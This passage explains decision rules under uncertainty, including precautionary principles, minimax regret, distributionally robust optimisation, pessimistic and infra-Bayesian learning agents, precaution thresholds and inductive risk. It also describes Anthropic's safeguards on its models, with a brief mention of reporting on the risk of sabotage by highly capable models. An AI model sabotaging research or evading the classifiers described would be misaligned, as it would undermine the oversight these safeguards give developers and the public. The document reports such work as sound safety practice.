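Peterson's other version is much weaker. It tells people to reject the act that is more likely to be fatal only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Consider two treatments for an illness:

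| | Death | Lasting disability | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 1% | 59% | 40% |
| Treatment 2 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

If a difference of one percentage point is enough, this version requires treatment 1. It conflicts with what Peterson calls an *Archimedean condition*, which says that a large enough improvement in the other outcomes can make up for some increase in the chance of a fatal one. Many patients would choose treatment 2 for that reason.

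Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's proof assumes too much. It requires that people can compare any two events by likelihood and any two outcomes by value, including fatal outcomes with non-fatal ones. Defenders of the principle want it mainly for cases where people cannot make these comparisons. Peterson thought the objection about comparing values was more important and suggested a way to extend the proof, but Boyer-Kassem doubted that it would work.

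Stewart shows that the argument can be extended to people who lack a complete ranking of outcomes or of likelihoods, as long as they find at least one option acceptable in any set of options. The conflict with the weaker version then requires only one pair of options like the two treatments, and treatment 2 only has to be acceptable, even if the patient cannot say whether it is better. So defenders cannot rescue these versions of the principle simply by saying that some values cannot be compared.

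The second result applies to any rule that always rejects an option with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. But calling such a rule "incoherent" is too strong. It forbids a trade that the Archimedean condition allows, and someone who thinks no benefit could justify the extra chance of catastrophe can consistently reject that condition, though they must then refuse treatment 2.

The result does not apply to Gardiner's principle, because patients who would choose treatment 2 care about the benefit it offers and so do not meet Rawls's second condition. The result also does not apply to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, because that rule lets a large enough benefit outweigh a higher chance of catastrophe.

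Stewart also discusses a two-stage rule that puts trade-offs before precaution. It keeps only the options that are best under at least one distribution in the set, then applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to them. Suppose a person can take $30, bet on black in Ellsberg's urn or bet on yellow. Whatever the urn contains, at least one of the bets has an expected value of $33 or more, so taking the $30 is never the best option and the two-stage rule removes it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule on its own would select the $30, the only safe option, because each bet might have no chance of winning.

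### Minimax regret as an alternative

Minimax regret also works without probabilities, but it compares each outcome with the best one possible in the same state. Decision theorists agree that people should discard an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, says that a rule like minimax regret is needed when several options remain, because nobody can show that one of them is the best and people can only look for a reasonable way to choose.

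Manski's example is a choice between two medical treatments, A and B. Suppose a large trial has these results, and nobody knows what happened to the patients who dropped out.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Dropped out | Possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% to 60% |
| B | 45% | 10% | 45% | 45% to 90% |

The lower end of each range assumes that none of the missing patients recovered, and the upper end assumes that they all did. A larger trial would not narrow the ranges if the same share of patients dropped out.

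Maximin selects A because its lowest recovery rate is 50 per cent and B's is 45. This 5-point difference decides the choice, even though B's highest rate is 30 points above A's. Minimax regret selects B, because a doctor who chooses A could miss up to 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points of recovery, while one who chooses B could miss at most 60 − 45 = 15.

A health service can reduce its largest regret further by giving different patients different treatments. Giving B to a fraction *d* of patients limits its regret to at most 40(1 − *d*) points if B is better and 15*d* points if A is better. The larger of these limits is smallest when the two are equal, at *d* = 40/55, or about 73 per cent, which reduces the largest regret from 15 points to about 11. Under maximin, the service would still give everyone A.

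*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares the two rules as ways of training AI programs. One program designs mazes and another learns to solve them. If the designer is rewarded only for the learner's low scores, it can wall off the exit, and the learner learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues instead rewarded the designer for the learner's regret, which they estimated by comparing its score with that of a second learner. An unsolvable maze gives the designer no reward, because both learners fail. The designer therefore built mazes that were difficult but solvable, and learners trained on them did better in unfamiliar mazes.

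Dennis and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, minimax regret selects a policy (a complete plan of action) that succeeds wherever success is possible. First, every result must be either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the difference between any two successes or any two failures. Second, there must be some policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, because it can only miss a better success or a milder failure. Any policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret rules it out.

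Maximin can choose a policy that fails where another would succeed. In an example from the paper, one policy scores 0 in both of two situations, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where nothing succeeds. Maximin chooses the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. That policy has a maximum regret of 100, compared with 1 for the other.

The theorem depends on failures being about equally bad. If the second policy scored −1,000 instead of −1, its largest regret would be 1,000 and minimax regret would also choose the policy that always scores 0. In many of the cases that worry Rawls and Gardiner, one kind of failure is likewise far worse than the others.

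Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the choice between the existing ones, which is another drawback. The town that needed a flood wall chose the low wall under this rule, with a largest regret of 12. Suppose someone proposes a reservoir that costs 60 to build and prevents all damage. After a severe flood, the town can sell the stored water for 55, so the reservoir's total cost is 60 in a mild flood and 5 in a severe one.

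| | Regret in a mild flood | Regret in a severe flood | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Low wall | 12 | 45 | 45 |
| High wall | 40 | 40 | **40** |
| Reservoir | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The council rejects the reservoir but switches from the low wall to the high one, although nothing about either wall has changed. Adding the reservoir as an option made the best possible result in a severe flood much better. This raised the low wall's largest regret from 12 to 45 but left the high wall's at 40. Stewart's two-stage rule can have a similar effect. Without the bet on yellow, the rule no longer rejects the $30 and ranks it above the bet on black.

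A defender of minimax regret can reply that the council learns from the reservoir option how much it could lose by building the low wall. But the council never intended to build the reservoir, and a contractor could have proposed it only to sell the high wall. Under maximin, adding an option never changes how the existing options rank against each other, though the new option may itself be chosen.

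## When conditions may differ from the data

Probabilities estimated from records may be wrong or out of date. Suppose a factory's records show that a pump fails in 1 per cent of months. The factory may have been lucky so far, and the true rate may be higher, or the rate may rise when a supplier changes the seals. Statisticians call this second kind of problem *distribution shift*, meaning a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which people rely on them.

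### The worst distribution near the estimate

*Distributionally robust optimisation* means choosing the act that minimises the largest expected loss over every distribution within a stated distance of the estimate. In symbols, the decision-maker chooses the act *x* that achieves

min_*x* max_*P* E_*P*[ℓ(*x*, *Z*)], over every *P* with *D*(*P*, *P̂*) ≤ *r*.

Here *Z* is the uncertain state, ℓ is the loss, *P̂* is the estimated distribution, *D* measures the distance between two distributions, and *r* is the largest distance allowed, called the radius. This applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to a set of distributions built around data.

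In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of all distributions that match them includes some that plentiful data would rule out. Many researchers now use a set of distributions close to an estimated one instead.

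A common choice of distance is *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If the estimate gives outcome *i* a probability of *q*ᵢ and the alternative gives it *p*ᵢ, the divergence is

KL(*P*, *P̂*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and the larger it is, the faster data would distinguish them. If the alternative is true and the divergence is 0.05 nats, each observation adds an average of 0.05 to the natural logarithm of the odds favouring the alternative. After 60 observations, the data will typically have multiplied those odds by e³, or about 20.

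Suppose the factory allows a divergence of 0.05 nats from its estimate of 1 per cent. The worst failure rate in the set is then about 5.5 per cent, because

0.055 × ln(0.055/0.01) + 0.945 × ln(0.945/0.99) ≈ 0.094 − 0.044 = 0.05.

If a failure costs 1,000 and a backup that prevents this loss rents for 30 a month, the backup is not worth renting at the estimated failure rate, since the expected loss without it is 10. The worst expected loss in the set is 55, so a factory following the robust rule rents the backup. With a radius of 0.01, the worst rate is 2.7 per cent and the expected loss is 27, so the factory does not rent.

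A distance is more useful when there are many outcomes, since with only two the owner could have named a highest plausible failure rate instead. The worst distribution multiplies each outcome's estimated probability by e^(*t* × loss), where *t* is set by the radius, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If losses of 0, 10 and 100 have estimated probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, a radius of 0.05 changes these to about 84.5, 10 and 5.5 per cent. Most of the extra probability goes to the largest loss, and the expected loss rises from 1.9 to 6.4.

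KL divergence is not symmetric. If the factory uses KL(*P̂*, *P*), the divergence of the estimate from the alternative, the same 0.05 nats allows a failure rate of up to 7.8 per cent instead of 5.5. The difference is greater if the pump has never failed and the estimate is zero. The usual version, KL(*P*, *P̂*), is infinite if *P* gives any probability to an outcome that has none under *P̂*, so the worst rate stays at zero whatever the radius. The reversed version allows a rate of up to 4.9 per cent. The usual version is therefore unsuitable for guarding against events missing from the record if the estimate gives them no probability.

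### How large should the set be?

An analyst can use statistics to choose a radius that allows for sampling error. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) describes a set that contains the true probabilities with approximately a chosen level of confidence. For KL divergence, two outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is 3.84/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of observations. With 1,000 months of pump data, the radius is about 0.0019 nats and the worst failure rate in the set is 1.7 per cent. With 100,000 months, the worst rate falls to 1.06 per cent.

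A set can give a reliable limit even if it often misses the true distribution, because the truth may lie outside the set in a harmless direction. Suppose a budget must cover the total of 20 uncertain costs whose errors follow a bell curve. A set that contains all 20 true costs with 95 per cent probability must extend 5.6 standard deviations in every direction, but 1.64 is enough for the budget to be sufficient 95 per cent of the time. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) shows that a divergence set can give nearly the best possible guarantees while rarely or never containing the truth. Requiring the set to contain the truth can therefore make a decision much too cautious.

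Another method is to test several radii on data not used in the estimate and keep the one that works best. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists such validation rules as one alternative to formulas that can be too conservative.

None of these methods can measure how much conditions will change. They assume that future observations will come from the same distribution as the old ones, and 1,000 months of data on the old seals contain no information about the new ones. The factory's radius of 0.05 is 26 times what sampling error justifies with that much data, so nearly all of it is an allowance for change, and the owner needs a reason other than the data for choosing it.

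One possible reason is a record of earlier changes. If the worst of five past changes of supplier raised the failure rate from 1 to 4 per cent, that was a divergence of 0.026 nats, though with only five changes on record, the sixth may be worse. The owner can also work backwards from the decision. The backup is worth renting if the failure rate exceeds 3 per cent, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.013 nats. The owner therefore need only judge whether new seals could plausibly triple the failure rate, which an engineer may be able to answer without estimating a divergence.

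### Which tails the set lets in

The choice of distance also matters when losses have no upper limit. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) showed that even a tiny KL radius around a heavy-tailed estimate can make the worst-case expected loss infinite. Suppose an insurer estimates that claims follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 has an infinite mean, yet its KL divergence from the estimate is only 0.9 nats. A mixture of one part of this distribution and 9,999 parts of the estimate is within 0.0001 nats of the estimate and still has an infinite mean.

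*Polynomial divergences* penalise large increases in probability more heavily. Around a Pareto estimate, they admit somewhat heavier tails and can give a finite worst case. Around a lognormal estimate (one where the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve), they exclude every Pareto tail and allow tails no heavier than those of a lognormal with a slightly larger spread. An analyst who fears that the lognormal estimate has the wrong kind of tail must then choose between a worst case that is always infinite and one that leaves out that possibility. Kruse and colleagues designed intermediate divergences for such cases.

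A finite worst case may still be far too high. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, studied how common distances between distributions affect estimates of tail risk, such as the average of the worst 1 per cent of losses. One of them, the *Wasserstein distance*, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In its simplest form, a radius of $10 allows losses to move by $10 on average. In the worst distribution, all of this movement is in the tail, which adds $1,000 to each of the worst 1 per cent of losses, or $100,000 to each of the worst 0.01 per cent.

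The true tail average rises much more slowly. With a Pareto exponent of 3, it becomes ten times as large for losses a thousand times as rare, while the amount the Wasserstein set adds becomes a thousand times as large. A set based on the *chi-square divergence*, a polynomial divergence, does better but still includes tails with exponents down to about 1.5, so its worst case becomes about a hundred times as large.

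Deo proposes estimating the tail from the largest observations, then using a divergence steep enough to exclude any heavier tail. In an example with a heavy-tailed distribution, these methods gave the following figures for the average of the worst 1 per cent of losses.

| Estimate at the centre of the set | Divergence | Worst case ÷ true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the tail | Deo's | 1.1 |
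| Fitted to the tail | Chi-square | 1.9 |
| Bell curve | Chi-square | 0.3 |

The bell curve described the tail so poorly that even the worst distribution near it understated the risk by 70 per cent. Deo also tested the new method on 30 samples of 200 Danish fire insurance claims. In 26 samples, its estimate for the worst 3 per cent was lower than the chi-square estimate but not below the average calculated from all the claims, while in the other four it was too low.

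Deo's set is smaller because it excludes tails heavier than the estimated one, so it offers little protection if that estimate is wrong. Kruse and colleagues wanted the set to include heavier tails because limited data are rarely enough to determine how heavy a tail is. An insurer with thousands of relevant claims has good reason to prefer Deo's method unless it expects the largest fires to become more common.

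### An agent that respects precedent

Unlike the factory, which made one decision, a program that acts repeatedly also affects what it will learn. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a theoretical agent for settings where designers cannot list every disaster in advance. The agent is a program that learns to earn rewards through experience.

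The agent has many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps just enough of the top ones for their combined probability to exceed a chosen level β, such as 95 per cent. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward, meaning the lowest expected reward under any of those models. Because this makes the agent reluctant to explore, it also has a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. At each step the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if the agent's figure is zero.

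Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve in a laboratory. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until someone opens the valve, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation made before then can favour the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the set, so opening the valve has a worst-case value of zero. The agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

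Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause such an event is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the probability the agent initially gave the gloomy twin. If *w* is 1 in 100,000, β must be at least 99.9999 per cent to keep this bound at or below 10 per cent. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the models are varied enough to include the twin, but it doesn't assume that anyone has thought of the valve.

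The agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

But the guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to try a new treatment, however promising, or do anything that its mentor would never do. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own results give no upper limit on how long the agent will need its mentor, and the calculations are too large to carry out except with very simple models.

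### The trapped arm

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning that uses ordinary probabilities for some questions and assumes the worst about others. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind and tested it on a gambling machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world that is all there is to learn. In a risky world the better-paying arm is also a trap that sometimes costs 1,000. (The reported figures imply 100 pulls in each run and a 1 per cent chance of this loss on each pull of the trapped arm.)

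The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm gave more reward and assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents, which assigned probabilities to both questions and chose the arm with the highest expected reward. The table gives each agent's median expected regret over a whole run.

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
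|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Assuming the worst protected the agent against a badly wrong probability, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times that of a well-informed Bayesian agent. The comparison in risky worlds also depends on how wrong the Bayesian agent was. Each pull of the better-paying arm adds an expected 9.6 to regret in a risky world, while each pull of the other arm adds 0.4 in a safe one. Avoiding the better-paying arm therefore lowers expected regret if the chance of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent that put this chance at 10 per cent, far below the true 99, would also have preferred the safer arm once it knew which was which.

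The main objection to planning for distribution shift is that an agent protected against every possible change cannot learn anything. In another of the experiments, the chance of a reward may change before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chooses the second arm because its lowest chance is higher. Even if the first arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time for a thousand pulls and the second only 40 per cent, the agent would not switch, because the chances might change before the next pull.

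Aryal and colleagues reply that the agent can learn if only some features are left open. In the trap experiment the payment rates were fixed, so the agent could work out which arm paid more. This is a good reply, but someone must still decide which features may vary, and the agent does not learn about those. Its median regret of 39.6 in the mostly safe worlds corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100. It never learned that the better arm was harmless, because it could learn this only by pulling that arm.

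### Preparing for a change or watching for it

The factory could also leave the pump without a backup, count failures, and rent a backup if the failure rate rises. Suppose it has 1,000 such pumps. About 10 fail in a normal month, and about 55 would fail in a month at the worst rate, so the owner would notice the change within a month. During that month, the factory would lose an expected 25 more per pump than if it had already rented backups. Going without backups saves 20 per pump in each month before the change, so this approach is cheaper if the change is at least two months away.

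A robust choice is more attractive when evidence arrives slowly. With a single pump, the owner needs about 60 months of data to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the rate has risen to 5.5 per cent. Waiting that long would cost an expected 60 × 25 = 1,500, or more than six years of savings.

A worst-case assumption is also more attractive when the first failure does irreversible harm. Counting failures works for pumps because the factory can survive a few. It would not work for a dam, and it works badly for the trapped arm, where the only way to learn about the danger is to risk it. Cohen and Hutter's agent partly avoids this problem by watching its mentor, which helps only if the mentor knows what is safe.

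Some methods combine the two approaches by letting the radius change with conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near the top of the range of forecast errors expected in current conditions, so the set is small in calm periods and grows in turbulent ones. A sudden change without warning would still leave the set too small. The factory could prepare for that by keeping enough backups to last the month it takes to notice the change.

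## When one kind of error costs far more than the other

The factory should rent a backup pump once the monthly chance of failure passes 3 per cent, even though the original pump will then still work in 97 months out of 100. An unnecessary backup wastes 30, while going without one when the pump fails costs 970 more than renting would have. When one error costs so much more than the other, people have reason to prepare for a failure that probably won't happen.

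### The threshold for a precaution

A *false alarm* occurs when someone takes a precaution against a harm that was not coming, and a *miss* when they skip it and the harm arrives. Let *F* be the net cost of a false alarm, *M* the net cost of a miss and *p* the probability of the harm. Taking the precaution risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Skipping it risks a miss, at an expected cost of *pM*. The precaution is worth taking if

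*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, people should act whenever the probability of harm is above 1 per cent. The same formula, with an *F* of 12 and an *M* of 50, gives the town's threshold of about 0.19 for preferring the low flood wall to none.

Both costs have to be net because precautions cost money and don't always work. If a precaution costs *c* and prevents a share *e* of a harm *H*, then *F* is *c*, *M* is *eH* − *c*, and the threshold is *c*/(*eH*). A precaution that prevents none of the harm is never worth taking, however large the harm is. With a cost of 1 and a harm of 100, the threshold is 1 per cent for a precaution that always works and 2 per cent for one that works half the time.

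Someone who acts at a probability of 1 per cent will do so needlessly about 99 times in 100, so a long run of false alarms does not prove bad judgement. The record can still show whether the probabilities were right. About ten harms should follow a thousand warnings at 1 per cent, and if none did, the warnings almost certainly overstated the danger. (This check is harder when the precaution prevents the harm without leaving a trace.)

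### How much to prepare for

The same reasoning applies to choosing an amount. Suppose a hospital stocks antivenom, and each unused dose is a loss of 1 unit while each missing dose is a loss of 99. An extra dose is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is above 1 per cent, so the hospital should stock up to the 99th percentile of demand, the level that demand exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 doses and a standard deviation of 20, the hospital should stock about 147 doses.

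| Cost of a shortage ÷ cost of a surplus | Buy another dose if the chance of needing it exceeds | Percentile to plan for | Doses to stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50th | 100 |
| 9 | 10% | 90th | 126 |
| 99 | 1% | 99th | 147 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9th | 162 |

A building client can use this rule to decide which completion date to plan on. If each day of delay costs nine times as much as each day the finished building stands empty, the client should plan on the date the builder has a 90% chance of meeting.

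In every row of the table, the hospital expects to use 100 doses. The cost of a shortage affects how many doses it should buy but is not evidence about how many people snakes will bite.

Forecasters who raise a probability because a miss would be serious can lead officials to take precautions that aren't worth their cost. Suppose forecasters think a harm has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening but report 2 per cent. An official whose threshold is 1 per cent then takes the precaution. If an unnecessary precaution costs *F* and a miss costs 99*F*, the expected cost of skipping the precaution was only 0.002 × 99*F*, or about 0.2*F*, while the expected cost of taking it was almost *F*. The cost of a miss was counted twice, first in the raised probability and again in the official's low threshold.

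### Smoke detectors

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied this reasoning to the body's defences and called it the *smoke-detector principle*. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because one that missed a fire would be far worse. Nesse argued that natural selection has adjusted defences such as vomiting, pain and anxiety similarly. If a poisoning does a thousand times as much harm as losing a meal, vomiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of poison is above about 1 in 1,000. Most bouts of vomiting could then be unnecessary even if the body is working perfectly. This may be why doctors can often suppress such responses safely, although they risk suppressing one that the patient needs.

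The principle explains how a well-designed detector can give frequent false alarms, but a faulty detector gives them too, so their frequency alone doesn't show that the design is good. False alarms can also do harm that is easy to overlook, by leading people to ignore the detector or take out its battery. If a household ignores half the alarms, the detector prevents at most half the harm, and the probability of danger at which it is worth sounding doubles.

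### How much evidence is enough?

Scientists can also make two kinds of error, accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Philosophers call the chance of making either error *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely settles a scientific claim, so scientists must judge whether it is strong enough to accept the claim, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

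Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 chemicals, 100 of which are harmful. Test scores for the harmless and harmful chemicals follow bell curves of the same width, but the harmful chemicals score two standard deviations higher on average. The regulator bans any chemical that scores above a cutoff.

| Share of harmless chemicals above the cutoff | Harmless chemicals banned | Harmful chemicals approved | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if approving a harmful chemical costs 20 |
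|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 36 | **81** | 765 |
| 27% | 247 | 8 | 255 | **407** |

Many fields customarily accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. This is much better than the other of these two standards if both errors are equally bad, but it leads to nearly twice the loss if approving a harmful chemical is 20 times as bad as banning a harmless one.

Some philosophers interpret the precautionary principle as a rule about evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes these "epistemic" versions from those that directly guide action.

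The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and let whoever makes the decision judge how bad each kind of error would be. This helps when several people will use the same finding. If a chemical has a 3 per cent chance of being harmful, a food regulator with a threshold of 1 per cent should ban it, while a manufacturer that seals it inside machinery and has a threshold of 10 per cent can keep using it. A scientist who announced only that the chemical was "harmful" or "safe" would mislead one of them.

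Rudner anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability must still accept that the probability is correct. That reply is not very convincing, because the scientist can report a range or otherwise describe the uncertainty. Heather Douglas gave a better reply in 2000 when she pointed out that scientists make uncertain judgements long before they calculate a probability. In studies of dioxin, for example, pathologists had to decide whether growths in rats' livers were tumours. If 20 of 100 rats clearly have tumours and another 10 are borderline, the rate could be from 20 to 30 per cent.

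The pathologists can and should publish both figures. But a large study involves dozens of such judgements, and nobody can report every combination. Scientists should follow Jeffrey's advice where they can, and otherwise at least say which error they tried harder to avoid, so that officials don't allow for its consequences a second time.

*The Politics of Certainty* argues that officials should sometimes act before scientists consider a claim established, and that they would need a rule for such cases even if scientists handled inductive risk properly. It adds that fair procedure may give officials reason to be very reluctant to act this early, and that this could justify limiting precautionary reasoning to serious environmental and public health disasters.

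### Waiting to find out

The threshold *F*/(*F* + *M*) applies when people must decide once, with what they know now. If they can instead wait and learn more, an irreversible choice has a further disadvantage, because it prevents them from using what they learn. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in a 1974 study of environmental preservation.

Suppose a town could build a dam that would bring a net benefit of 60 but flood a valley containing a rare plant. The plant is equally likely to be worth 100 as a source of medicine or worth nothing. Building the dam now has an expected value of 60 − 0.5 × 100 = 10, so it looks better than never building it. But suppose researchers will know the plant's value in a year, and delaying the dam by a year costs 5. If the town waits and builds only if the plant is worthless, the expected value is 0.5 × (60 − 5) = 27.5.

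The extra 17.5 comes from being able to act on what the researchers find. If they were going to learn nothing, waiting would just leave the town 5 worse off. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay only when useful information is coming or someone can obtain it.

Sometimes delay is the irreversible choice. Suppose a new disease has a 30 per cent chance of spreading and would cause a loss of 100 if it did. A vaccination campaign costs 20, and officials will know in a month whether the disease is spreading.

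- If vaccination would still work perfectly in a month, waiting has an expected cost of only 0.3 × 20 = 6, so officials should wait.
- If it would then prevent only half the loss, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × (20 + 50) = 21, so they should vaccinate now.
- If it would then be useless, waiting has an expected cost of 30.

Both sides of a climate policy debate can appeal to irreversibility, since money spent on a wind farm is hard to recover and carbon dioxide is hard to remove from the atmosphere. They have to compare how much each choice would limit later options, and how soon they will learn something that would change their decision.

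A precaution is easier to justify if people can drop it later. A false alarm then does less harm, because they need to keep the precaution only until better evidence arrives, and this lowers the threshold for taking it.

### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

The AI company Anthropic took such a precaution when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a danger threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below one. The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

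Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model reached that threshold. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Opus 4 had done so much better in tests than the previous model that Anthropic could not rule out the need for the safeguards.

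The safeguards included more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. They also included *classifiers*, smaller AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related material. The classifiers needed moderate extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Anthropic could remove or relax the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Because unnecessary safeguards would do little harm, and going without necessary ones could help someone build a weapon, the decision was sensible even if the danger was fairly unlikely.

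But being unable to rule out a danger does not establish how likely it is. If models keep improving faster than the tests, developers will never be able to rule the danger out, and a temporary precaution will become permanent. Anthropic (2026) reported a problem of this kind in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

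Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Its own uncertainty had been enough to justify safeguards it could afford, but the company found that this uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading others. The formula predicts this, because a more expensive precaution is justified only if the probability of harm is higher.

Anthropic (2026) faced the same difficulty with another threshold, for models that can automate AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but said it was becoming harder to be confident that a model had not reached it. It had therefore promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable new models whether or not they reached the threshold.

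The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps protections at least as strong as those on Opus 4. It no longer lists specific controls for more capable future models, but describes the arguments for safety that a developer should be able to make. The company also says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations without regard to what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the February rewrite that introduced these changes, argues that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

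The original question is largely settled for later models. By September 2026 Anthropic had judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The doubt is now about a higher threshold, whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not.

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate many legitimate users but thought that misuse could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier then reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. A missed dangerous question could still do as much harm as before, but the new classifier was better at telling harmless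 questions from dangerous ones, so Anthropic could leave a smaller safety margin. Fable 5 still diverted questions about professional research in fields such as virology.

In November 2026 Anthropic took a more expensive precaution. It paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the releases are to wait until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. Anthropic said no safety incident prompted the training delay.

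### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

Someone who acts on a 1 per cent chance of harm may have no special dislike of risk, since the decision is justified if missing a real harm would be far worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. *Risk-avoidance*, a separate reason for caution, means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

Buchak's theory starts from an unusual way of calculating expected utility. List an act's outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, then add each improvement on the one before, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak replaces that probability with a function *r* of it, which describes the person's attitude to risk. The *risk-weighted expected utility*, or REU, is

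REU = *u*(*x*₁) + Σ *r*(probability of at least *x*ᵢ) × [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)], summed from *i* = 2 to *n*.

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², less likely improvements are discounted more heavily, and the result equals the average utility of the worse of two independent tries. If *r* is zero for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts, which is maximin.

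In Buchak's example, someone must choose between studying law and studying music. Success as a musician has a utility of 10, success as a lawyer has 1, and failure at either has 0. The chance of success is 0.1 in music and 0.99 in law.

| | Law | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.1 × 10 = **1** |
| REU with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 0.99² × 1 = **0.9801** | 0.1² × 10 = 0.1 |

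With squared probabilities, law would still be the better choice if success in music had a utility of 90.

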